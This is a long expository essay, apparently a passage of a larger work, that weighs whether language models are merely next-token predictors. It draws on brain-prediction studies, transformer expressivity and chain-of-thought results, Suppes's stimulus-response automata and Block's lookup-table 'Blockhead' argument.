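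A word's vector carried information about the brain signal up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker began the word. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, the signal before the spoken word began matched GPT-2's prediction, and the signal afterward matched the word the speaker said. Brain activity about 400 milliseconds after a word began was also higher when GPT-2 had given that word a low probability. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain, like a language model, constantly predicts the next word.

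However, the early signal could appear even if the brain predicted nothing. In a detective story, the word before "Holmes" is probably "Sherlock", so a regression can use the vector of "Holmes" to estimate the brain's response to "Sherlock". Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. They first found the same early signal in magnetic brain recordings from three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes. Then they replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the audiobook.

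A word's vector also carried information about the sound before the word began, and carried more when the word was easy to predict. An audio recording can't predict anything, so the effect must come from regularities in the language. It also appeared in the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used. The effect remained after removing repeated word pairs, and also after subtracting the part of each vector that the previous word's vector could account for. The finding about wrong guesses might have the same explanation, because GPT-2 derives its wrong guesses from the preceding words, so the guesses also carry information about those words.

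Schönmann and colleagues do not deny that the brain predicts. They note that people's reading times and brain responses vary with even small differences in how predictable a word is. The review *Linguistics and human brain* reports this for the N400, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. But a predictable word may also be easier to fit into the sentence once it appears, so a response after the word is only indirect evidence that the brain predicted it. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* takes the sensible view that comprehension probably involves both prediction and later integration.

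### Why do language models fit brain data?

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) tested how well the internal activity of 43 language models could predict brain recordings from people who read or heard the same text. The best model overall, a large version of GPT-2, scored close to 100% on two of the three datasets and 32% on the third, in which people listened to stories.

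These scores are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers divided each correlation by an estimate of the highest correlation any model could achieve given the noise in brain recordings. That ceiling was only 0.32 for the most reliable dataset, so a perfect score there means a raw correlation of about 0.32.

Models that predicted the next word better also tended to fit the brain better (*r* = 0.44), while performance on other language tasks did not correlate with brain fit. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that prediction shapes the brain's language system. They also found that untrained models, with random weights, scored well above chance, so some of the resemblance must come from the networks' design rather than their training.

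Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, explain the link with next-word prediction differently. They measured how well 97 representations of text, such as word vectors and the layers of various language models, fitted brain scans of five people listening to stories. The fit correlated strongly with how well a representation could predict the next word (0.847). But it correlated just as strongly with how well the representation could be used to reconstruct the others (0.864), and nearly as strongly with how well it could reconstruct one from an English-to-German translation program (0.780).

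The first correlation is not enough to show that the brain aims to predict words. By the same reasoning, the third would show that it aims to translate English into German, a language none of the listeners spoke fluently. Antonello and Huth suggest that a representation containing a lot of information about language will do well on all three measures. Next-word prediction is a good way to discover such information, but the brain may discover it differently.

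Their second argument is based on the layers of GPT-2. Later layers are generally better at predicting the next word, but the fit to the brain scans peaked between 60% and 80% of the way through the network and then fell sharply. In the small version of GPT-2, the twelfth and last layer explained nothing in the scans beyond what the ninth already explained. If some part of the brain represented next-word predictions as GPT-2 does, the last layer should have explained something extra there.

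A defender of predictive coding can reply that the brain predicts meanings rather than particular words. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but say it is too vague to test until someone specifies what would count against it. They also accept that brain scans may be too coarse to detect the predictions, and they don't regard their results as evidence against the theory. *Brain-AI convergence*, a more recent review, still describes language comprehension as hierarchical predictive coding, and cites computational work showing that experience is enough to learn language functions once thought innate. But this work shows only that such learning is possible, and children might learn these functions in another way.

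### People are bad at guessing the next token

People are much worse than GPT-3 at predicting the next token, which one might not expect if they learned language in much the same way. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which 60 people made 18,530 guesses about texts from the web. After each guess, players saw the correct token and guessed the next one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. A model with 125 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of GPT-3, beat every player. Practice hardly helped, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses still scored between 26% and 32%.

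Part of the gap arises because the software splits words into tokens in an unfamiliar way. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. In a second experiment, they asked people how likely one token was compared with another, and people again did worse than small models. This result is less reliable because some players found the scoring confusing and people are generally poor at estimating exact probabilities.

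People did better in a similar test by Goldstein and colleagues, in which 50 people guessed each upcoming word of the podcast. The average person was right 28% of the time, but the group's most popular guess was right about 36% of the time, about as often as GPT-2. The words that people found easy to guess were mostly those that GPT-2 gave a high probability (*r* = 0.79).

A low score in a word-guessing game doesn't refute predictive coding, because a brain could predict the sound or gist of a sentence even if the person can't name the next word. The models have also stored far more general knowledge than any person, which *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) mentions as a possible reason for their advantage.

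The game shows that predicting text well is different from using language well. GPT-2 predicts tokens better than people do, yet people write more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to estimate how likely another writer was to choose each possible continuation.

People tend to slow down when they read unexpected words. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log *p*, where *p* is the word's probability given the words before it. This is the same quantity as a language model's loss on that word. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) used surprisal from 17 models in three families to predict how long people spent on each word of some stories and newspaper editorials. Within each family, the larger models predicted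 the text better but predicted reading times worse.

The larger models fit human reading times worse partly because they had seen so much text that they could often predict names at which human readers slowed down. In a follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, Oh (2023) found that most models of a modern size fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and that more training made the fit worse. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day would need about 180 years to hear two billion.

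Schrimpf and colleagues found that larger models fit brain recordings better, so whether a better predictor is more like a person seems to depend on what researchers measure.

### Language and thought

Evelina Fedorenko, who helped compare the 43 models, has also argued that language and thought are largely separate in the brain. In *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought* (2024), she, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson point to people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language after brain damage. Some can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what another person believes. In healthy people, the brain's language areas show little activity during such tasks.

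The brain comparisons are limited evidence about the brain as a whole, because Schrimpf and colleagues used only recordings from brain areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. They report that the models fit the rest of the brain less well. Alexander's favourite example is a person doing a maths problem, and most of that work probably happens outside the areas where the models fit best.

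The separation exists in human brains, but an artificial network need not divide the work in the same way. Text contains a lot of arithmetic, and the only reliable way to predict the token after a long sum is to do the sum. Goldstein and colleagues wrote that language models cannot think and simply echo the statistics of their input. Their experiment did not test that claim, and the model they used dates from 2019.

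### Acting on the world and learning from reward

People can respond to a prediction error by acting as well as by revising their beliefs. In the example of the loud sound, a person could step back until the sound was as quiet as expected. Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generating Meaning* that this makes living things deeply different from language models. They say living things learn how the world works by acting on it for their own purposes, whereas a language model learns passively from text. A child can lift a cup to find out whether it is full, but when a language model learns from a fixed body of text, its predictions don't affect which token comes next.

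One reply is that text describes many experiments by other people, so a model can learn from actions it never took. Another is that a chatbot in use affects its own input, since it reads each token it produces. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because the model learns nothing lasting from what happens.

But companies also train chatbots with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Alexander's essay opens with this point, which the journalist Kelsey Piper had made in objecting to the phrase "next-token predictor". Her commenters replied that such training only adds layers to a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction.

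After reinforcement learning, a model still gives a probability to every possible next token. But these probabilities now also reflect which tokens have tended to earn a high score, so they no longer estimate which token a human writer would have put next. Calling a current chatbot "just a next-token predictor" is therefore inaccurate even as a description of how it learned.

The description doesn't fit people very well either. Like Skinner's rats, people learn from reward as well as from prediction, and Alexander says only that predictive coding is the most powerful of the brain's learning algorithms. Goldstein and colleagues think the brain probably has other objectives besides prediction, and they leave open for future research whether prediction errors drive how children learn language. There is good evidence that human brains are sensitive to what is predictable, but it is much less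 certain that they acquire most of their knowledge by prediction, which Alexander's comparison requires.

### What a learning rule leaves open

A good part of Alexander's argument survives even if predictive coding is wrong, because it can rely on evolution instead. He considers the comparison with evolution slightly off, since it matches the outer process in humans with the learning rule in machines. It is still the safest part of his case, because evolution is known to have produced creatures that can do algebra. So we can't conclude that a model only strings likely words together just because it learned by predicting tokens.

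Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example that it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers on AI risk. Doctors who write up cases of a new disease they don't understand only have to record what happens to each patient, but a system has to work out how the disease progresses to predict the next line of the case history. A weak model can use the fact that "cough" and "fever" often occur together, while a more accurate one would need something like a theory of the disease.

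You can't tell from the rule alone which of these a model has learned. *Séb Krier needs to rethink* (2026), a blog post, compares "produce the next word" to escaping a simple maze by keeping one hand on the wall. The trick works, but knowing it tells you nothing about the maze's layout. When asked in the post to retell a fairy tale about a princess and a dragon with a hero called XP-708-DQ, Claude turned the story into science fiction, with an android for the princess and a rogue warship for the dragon, but kept the order of events. Next-token prediction doesn't explain why the rest of the story changed along with the name.

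A model that predicts the next word has not necessarily learned a theory of anything. N-gram models, some of the oldest language models, predict the next word from counts of which words have followed the last few, and nobody credits them with a theory of disease, for example. A learning rule can also make some things harder to learn. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* attributes certain failures to next-token training itself rather than to the design of the network.

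The same uncertainty affects the comparison with people. Within each model family that Oh and Schuler studied, the small and large models had the same learning rule and generally the same training text, yet they learned to expect different words. People and language models differ far more, both in what they learn from and in how they are built. Even if predictive coding proved entirely correct, researchers would still have to test a language model or look inside it to find out whether it had learned what people learn about tigers or addition.

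## How much can a purely reactive system compute?

A system built from simple reactions can't do very much if it responds only to the present stimulus, but it can do much more if it also reacts to its own earlier responses. Psychologists argued about this in the 1960s with rats and pigeons in mind, and computer scientists have since proved similar results about language models.

### Letting the last response serve as memory

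A finite automaton has finitely many internal states and reads a string of symbols one at a time. Its next state depends only on its present state and the symbol it reads. To define one, you list its states, the symbols it can read, the state it starts in, the next state for each pair of state and symbol, and the states that count as accepting. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol. A thermostat with one bit of internal state works like a two-state finite automaton.

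After Chomsky's attack on Skinner, many linguists claimed that stimulus-response theory could not explain any central part of language learning, even in principle. Suppes (1969), in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata*, replied with a theorem. For any connected finite automaton, there is a stimulus-response model that comes to match it, state for state, in the limit of training. (An automaton is connected if some string of symbols leads from its starting state to each of the others.)

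Suppes needed something in the model to act as the internal state. He first tried whatever the animal had learned so far. That failed because learning a new link turns the animal into a different automaton, whereas an automaton can change state without learning anything. He then used the animal's previous response, so that the animal learns to respond to the combination of its last response and the current stimulus. This is plausible because the sensation of turning left, for example, can be part of the next stimulus, as in Watson's reflex chains.

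Suppes gives the example of a rat in a maze with a black or white card at each junction. After a left turn, the experimenter rewards the rat for going left at a black card and right at a white one. After a right turn, the rewards are the other way round, so the rat should go right at black and left at white. In other words, black means "repeat your last turn" and white means "switch". A fully trained rat that has just turned left might meet these cards:

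| Junction | Previous turn | Card | Turn | White cards so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Black | Left | 0 |
| 2 | Left | White | Right | 1 |
| 3 | Right | Black | Right | 1 |
| 4 | Right | White | Left | 2 |
| 5 | Left | White | Right | 3 |
| 6 | Right | Black | Right | 3 |

The rat turns right whenever it has passed an odd number of white cards and left whenever it has passed an even number. It tracks whether the number is odd or even without counting. It could not do this by responding to the present card alone, because the correct turn at a black card is left at junction 1 and right at junction 3. The maze can be any length, because the rat only needs to know its last turn.

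Training can be proved to work because, in the model, it never undoes a correct link, and after the first few trials there is always at least a small fixed chance of forming any missing link. The rat needs only four links, one for each combination of turn and card, plus one for the starting signal, so with probability 1 it will eventually have them all.

The psychologists Suppes consulted disagreed about whether a real rat could learn this, but most were confident that pigeons could. He reports in a footnote that Phoebe Diebold and Ebbey Ebbesen had already trained two pigeons to act as two-state automata. The birds easily produced sequences of several hundred responses, with an error rate well under 1%.

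Two pigeons described in a footnote are not much evidence. The experimenters also showed each pigeon a stimulus that stood for its previous response, so it didn't have to remember that response. The pigeon only had to learn the right response to each combined display, which a stateless system could do. The internal state belonged to the pigeon and the apparatus taken together.

### Too many states and too little time

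The theorem also applies to plans, at least in one formal sense. Some critics of stimulus-response theory described plans as hierarchies of "TOTE" units, short for test, operate, test, exit. Someone hammering in a nail, for example, checks whether it sticks out, hits it, checks again, and stops when it is flush. Suppes showed that a stimulus-response model can come to match any such hierarchy, so a sequence of unmediated reactions can have the structure of a plan.

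In *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies*, Suppes (1969) replied to objections from the computer scientist Michael Arbib. One was that an animal's senses would be overloaded if they had to carry a full record of its progress through a plan as well as information about the world. Another was that an animal could never learn so many links between stimuli and responses in time. A hierarchy of eight units with four states each has 4⁸ = 65,536 possible combinations of states, and in Arbib's view an animal could never finish learning the right response to each one separately.

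Suppes called this "negative dogma" rather than negative proof, because Arbib had not shown that any well-understood mental task needs so many states. Adding two numbers in columns needs only two states, one for when there is a digit to carry and one for when there isn't. Suppes also noted that 100 coin flips have 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, yet anyone can flip a coin 100 times. The coin example shows that a simple process can have a vast number of possible histories, but not that speaking a language is such a process. Suppes admitted that if an animal had to learn a very large number of links one by one, it would run out of time.

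The philosopher R. J. Nelson objected that Suppes had been too quick to identify internal states with outputs. Someone who adds in their head can carry a one without showing it. Suppes agreed in 1975, but he thought the theorem's main limitation was its assumption about feedback. The theorem requires the trainer to give the correct response after each mistake, as when a child says that 7 + 5 is 11 and the teacher says "12" rather than just "wrong". A trainer can do this only for visible steps.

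When a learner is told only whether its final answer is right, like the one who classified line drawings, Suppes and his former student William Rottmayer could prove only that the model comes to give the same answers as the automaton. It need not go through matching states on the way. Suppes also accepted that a result about the limit of training reveals little about real learning. A useful theory would predict roughly when a learner will make their last mistake, and the prediction would have to fit how long people take. So the theorem refutes the claim that stimulus-response learning cannot do such things in principle, but it gives no reason to think that children learn to talk this way.

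### One pass of a transformer, and many

Most language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. A longer input adds calculation within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the model can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps in a single pass.

According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results suggest that a single pass can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits that have a fixed number of layers, have components that can each add up many inputs at once, and don't grow too fast as the input gets longer. The rat's task is within this limit because such a circuit can count all the white cards at once and check whether the total is odd.

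Following five cups while someone swaps them two at a time is harder, because the effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left the cups. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is correct, no transformer can do this in one pass for arbitrarily long sequences of swaps. A transformer may still manage short sequences.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) studies what changes when a transformer can write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Each pass applies the same fixed function, but to a longer text that includes whatever the model has written so far.

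They proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton by writing down the automaton's state after each symbol. At each step, the model reads the present state from the last token written, finds the next symbol in the original input, works out the new state from the two, and writes it down. For the cups, this would mean writing out their order after every swap. Suppes used the same device, with the previous response serving as the internal state.

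How much a transformer gains depends on how many steps it can write. For an input of length *n*, Merrill and Sabharwal found:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything a finite automaton can, and some harder problems |
| Up to a polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

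To go beyond finite automata, they showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer with finitely many internal states and an unlimited tape that it reads and writes one square at a time. At each step, the transformer writes only what has changed, rather than the whole tape. It looks back through these records to work out what is on a particular square.

These results assume that the transformer's numbers become slightly more precise as the text grows. They also idealise attention, the mechanism for looking back, so that it spreads evenly over some tokens and ignores the rest, and they require small changes to the standard design. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues that needs only finite precision. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their constructions show only that suitable weights exist, and that training might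 not find them.

The intermediate steps don't have to be words, as long as the result of each step is available to the next. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that do extra rounds of computation without writing anything, for example by running the same layers repeatedly. It cites a proof that these looped transformers can perform any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

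### Using Gemini as a general-purpose computer

Results of this kind are about transformers that could exist. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) proved that an actual model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, is computationally universal, meaning that it can carry out any algorithm, given enough time and memory.

The proof by Schuurmans and colleagues uses a simple machine called a Lag system. At each step it reads the first two symbols of a string, writes one or two symbols at the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. If the string is *abc* and the rule for *ab* is to write *d*, the string becomes *bcd*. They translated a small universal Turing machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules, put the rules in a prompt, and checked that Gemini gave the right output for every one. Because the rules simulate a universal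 machine, Gemini can run any algorithm by applying them repeatedly.

The proof requires Gemini to always give the same output for the same input, so the researchers turned off the randomness in its token choice. The model must also be run in an unusual way, with software that shows it the rules and two symbols at a time from the front of the string, then adds its output to the back. For 16 of the rules, Gemini must write two symbols instead of one. Without these rules the string could never grow, and the system would be weaker than a Turing machine. The string must also be able to grow without limit, which no physical device allows.

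The surrounding software moves the text along but doesn't determine what is written. The method is also very slow. By the paper's formula, moving one square to the right on the simulated tape can take *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n* steps for a string of *n* symbols. For a string of 100 symbols, that is 980,400 calls to Gemini.

### Do errors add up?

The universality proof requires Gemini to apply every rule correctly every time. In ordinary use, language models make mistakes, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued in lectures that autoregression makes these mistakes disastrous. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course. An answer of *n* tokens then stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.01, this probability is about 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.00004 for 1,000, so almost every long answer would go wrong.

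The formula is right if every token carries the same risk of error and errors can't be corrected. Column addition without checking comes close to meeting these conditions. Suppes modelled schoolchildren's sums this way, by multiplying the chances of getting each digit and each carry right. A child who gets 98% of digits and 95% of carries right would answer 47 + 15 correctly about 0.98² × 0.95 ≈ 91% of the time, and would do worse on longer sums. Errors therefore compound for people too, and nobody concludes from this that children can't think.

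Errors also last in Suppes's maze. A rat that makes one wrong turn has odd and even swapped until a second mistake swaps them back, even if it follows the rule perfectly in between. With a 1% chance of error at each junction, the probability that it turns the right way at junction 100 is (1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2 ≈ 0.57, little better than chance.

LeCun's argument fails if the system can recover from errors. Suppose a model goes off course with probability 0.01 at each token, but once off course has a probability of 0.05 at each token of recovering. As the text gets longer, the probability that the model is on course approaches 0.05/(0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 0.83. The argument is also much weaker if most tokens don't matter, since most answers can be worded in many acceptable ways. If only 10 tokens in a 100-token answer could ruin it, the probability of success would be 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

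A lot therefore depends on whether language models can catch their own mistakes. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which argued that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Since then, companies have trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This rewards any chain of thought that reaches the right answer, including one that goes back to fix an error. A model can often get outside feedback as well, for example by running the code it has written. LeCun's calculation is a good reason to distrust a long chain of dependent steps that nobody checks, but not every chain an autoregressive model produces goes unchecked.

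### Universal computers that nobody would call intelligent

Simple reactions are enough to perform any computable task if the system can react to its own outputs and has enough memory. But this universality is hard to treat as a sign of intelligence, because very crude systems have it too. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a 4-gram model, which chooses its next word based on the last three, can simulate any Turing machine if it contains the right entries and can write two symbols at a time.

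Lewandowski and colleagues repeated the earlier proof for Meta's Llama 4, with a smaller set of 1,857 rules, and then studied untrained networks with random weights. They kept these weights fixed and trained a codebook to translate the symbols of a Lag system into inputs for the network, and its outputs back into symbols. For networks above a certain size, they could find a codebook that made the network apply all 1,857 rules correctly, so it too was a universal computer.

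To some extent, the training had moved into the codebook, but the codebook only translates symbols, and the network still has to combine two of them to produce the right output. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training on text gives a language model "programmability", not its computing power. Programmability means that people can get the model to do what they want by asking in ordinary language.

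They also argue that a language model's failure at a task can't be due to a basic limit on what it can compute, because some prompt would have made it succeed. This is true under their assumptions, but it does little to show that the model is intelligent. The prompt that works might be a complete program for the task, in which case whoever wrote it has done most of the thinking. A laptop is also a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, but it can't play chess until someone installs a chess program.

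## If the responses are right, does it matter how they are produced?

A machine could in principle hold a sensible conversation on any subject without doing anything that resembles thinking. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised this problem for Turing's test in 1956, pointing out that a machine could pass by using an astronomically large lookup table that pairs each possible input with a stored output. Block rediscovered the idea in 1981 and worked it out in detail, and philosophers often call his version of the machine Blockhead.

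### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's machine takes an hour-long typed Turing test. Nobody can type more than a certain amount in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers list all the conversations in which the machine's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. What counts as sensible depends on the context, so nonsense is a sensible reply if the judge types "Let's see you talk nonsense".

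Once the list is complete, the machine works like this:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and prints its fourth sentence.

The machine continues in this way until the hour is up. If the judge asks whether Aunt Bertha likes rain, the machine might print "Only from indoors". If the judge then asks why, the machine prints a reason that fits its earlier answer, because a programmer wrote that reason for a conversation that began in exactly this way.

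The programmers could also arrange the replies as a tree, with a branch for everything the judge might say next, so that they store each shared opening only once. Even so, the tree would be enormous. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, there would be 1,000 branches after one turn, a million after two, and 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ after thirty. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about ten billion replies. Block considers a much larger figure. He starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for the hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

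Block was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever stimuli come along. His machine is intelligent by that definition, but he thought it obvious that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, the definition is wrong even if nobody ever builds the machine, because a possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He compares this to a definition of life that implies that paper clips are alive, which you could reject without being able to say what life is.

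The example also applies to physical behavior. Eyes and ears can't register differences below a certain size, so a body can receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time. Programmers could in principle list those too and store a movement for each, which would produce a robot that behaves like a person in every situation. The fixed time limit isn't much of a weakness because people have one too; as Block says, no human could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years.

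### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says that all the intelligence his table-driven machine shows belongs to its programmers. He doesn't think this is true of every computer program. If programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he argues, the solutions it found would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even though the parents helped shape it. But when the table-driven machine makes a pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun for that exact conversation. This part of his argument doesn't apply to AlphaGo, because its engineers did not choose its moves.

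Another objection is that Block has simply changed the meaning of "intelligent", since people normally judge intelligence by what someone says and does. He answers with the story of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, waits for the reply, copies that on the first board, and carries on in this way. He seems to be playing brilliantly, but the grandmasters are really playing each other. The ordinary concept of intelligence therefore already allows for performances that are misleading about the performer. (A colleague told Block that the story is true.)

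Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is too simple, or lacks "richness", not because it copies replies that people thought of. He says in a footnote that the machine would be just as stupid if the same table had come into existence by a cosmic accident and nobody had thought of the replies. He admits that he can't say much about what richness is, though it may involve learning and abstract principles of problem solving. This vagueness doesn't matter for the table, which is clearly too simple, but it matters a lot for a neural network, because Block gives no way to tell how much richness is enough.

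Block accepts, however, that a system can be intelligent without processing information as we do. He imagines that we meet Martians who talk as we do, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently. Perhaps Martians reason directly in the sentences of their spoken language, while people first translate what they hear into some inner code. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. He rules out certain ways of producing behaviour but doesn't require any particular way, so his argument doesn't support critics who say only that a language model doesn't think the way people do.

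### "What if you turned out to be one?"

The objection closest to the parity argument is the question of what Block would say if people, including him, turned out to work as his machine does. In reply, Block compared himself to an atheist. His answer, which he wasn't sure of, relies on a theory about words such as "gold" and "tiger". According to this theory, "gold" refers to whatever kind of stuff the familiar samples are made of, even if nobody knows what that is. If "intelligence" works the same way, it refers to whatever kind of processing goes on in people, even if that is table lookup.

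In a footnote to this answer, Block takes a harder line. He suggests that words like "tiger" and "intelligent" also carry some minimal description, so that tigers could turn out to be robots but not ideas. He would argue that searching a list of stored conversations likewise falls below the minimum for intelligence. On this view, if people turned out to be lookup tables, they would not be intelligent.

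This matters to the parity argument, which depends on the premises that people only react and that people are intelligent. Critics usually attack the first premise. Following Block's footnote, they could instead argue that if people only reacted the way his machine does, they would not be intelligent. Defenders of the parity argument can reply that people who design bridges and prove theorems are the clearest examples of intelligence we have, so it would be more reasonable to accept that a lookup table can be intelligent than to deny that any human being is. The defenders probably have the stronger argument.

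But people are not lookup tables, so the exchange doesn't tell us much about actual people or machines. Block points out that his critics easily think of replies to his arguments, and that nobody can seriously believe someone recorded both the arguments and the replies long ago and put them into the critics' brains. A human brain also has perhaps 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, far too few to store 10⁹⁰ replies.

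### Is something wrong with the machine's behaviour?

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but disagrees about why. *Behaviorism and psychologism* (Ben-Yami, 2005) argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He concludes that the example actually supports a version of behaviourism. In his view, which he credits to Wittgenstein, as far as psychology is concerned there could be chaos inside a person's head.

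One reason to be suspicious of the machine's behaviour is that people use language for more than exchanging sentences. Someone who says "It's getting dark" usually says it because it is getting dark, and may then turn on a lamp. Block's machine responds only to the words of the conversation, so it would print the same sentence at noon and couldn't report how long the last reply took.

This is a good reason not to define intelligence by performance in an hour-long typed conversation. It is less effective against the robot version, which stores a suitable response to every sequence of sights and sounds and would turn on the lamp at dusk. Anyone who thinks the robot is unintelligent must either find something wrong with what it does or agree with Block that its internal workings matter.

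### Does the size of the table matter?

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, wrote that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block's tree grows this way, since each extra turn multiplies its branches by 1,000. The philosopher Daniel Dennett therefore suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that avoids the explosion, a definition that rules out the table.

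Block replied that Dennett's suggestion concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on how a system produces its responses. He also asked what "averts" means. If postponing the explosion is enough, a smaller version of his machine might qualify. Its programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, and have the machine imitate someone who gets bored and changes the subject. But if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also work only because the problems people face are short enough.

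Block thinks some systems avoid the explosion but are arguably still not intelligent. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the results to move a robot just as you would. A longer conversation only means solving the same equations more times, so the work doesn't explode. Block admits that he lacks the space to argue this case properly. It is much less convincing than the lookup table, because whatever happens in your brain when you think has some counterpart in the calculation, so the computer can hardly be too simple to be intelligent.

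The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks philosophers should give much more attention to computational complexity, the study of how quickly the time and memory needed for a task grow as the task gets bigger. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that computers following fixed rules can never see that their own rules are consistent. According to the Kurzweil Library's *How computational complexity will revolutionize philosophy*, Aaronson suggests that Penrose could instead say that a lookup table is possible in principle but needs far too many resources in practice. The difference between people and machines would then be one of computational complexity. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, also accepts the mathematician Gil Kalai's point that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist but be practically impossible to find.

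Practical limits on storage help anyone who treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence, but they don't rescue the definition that Block attacked, since a definition has to cover merely possible machines as well as real ones. No table with 10⁹⁰ entries can exist in our universe, so a real machine that talks sensibly about whatever the judge brings up must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. What it does might not be very clever, though. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words such as "father" and printing a stock question about them. Block recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

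The computer scientist Drew McDermott has questioned whether even the lookup table is obviously unintelligent. Suppose scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, and software rewrote it to run faster by calculating more results before the conversation and storing them. If the software kept doing this long enough, the result could be a lookup table. McDermott argues that anyone who would credit the original model with mental states should credit the faster version with them too.

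One objection is that the thinking took place when the software worked out the entries, and that the table only records it, as a film records a chess match. McDermott's example does show that a system can do much of its computation before anyone uses it. AlphaGo's policy network is a real example, since it took a great deal of computation to train but takes only a few milliseconds to run. Someone who counts only those milliseconds may be leaving out most of the computation.

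### Judging people and machines by what they do

Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines' intelligence by their behaviour, as people normally judge one another's. They take general intelligence to be the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. They say we infer other people's understanding from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads, and that although no single test is decisive, the evidence builds up.

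Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises the three levels of evidence for general intelligence that Chen and colleagues consider. The lowest level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues think that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

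According to this argument, the same behaviour should count equally as evidence of intelligence in people and machines, even if they work in different ways.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues in a comment at Daily Nous that it does matter how responses are produced. He says that a lookup table could handle any task that goes through a keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent. When we infer intelligence from behaviour, we are looking for the best explanation of that behaviour, so we should use everything we know about its origin. A glance is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery store is fruit, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had spent years making things that only look like fruit. Similarly, we know that a person answering a question has a human brain and isn't secretly using a phone, and we know that engineers built a chatbot to produce such answers.

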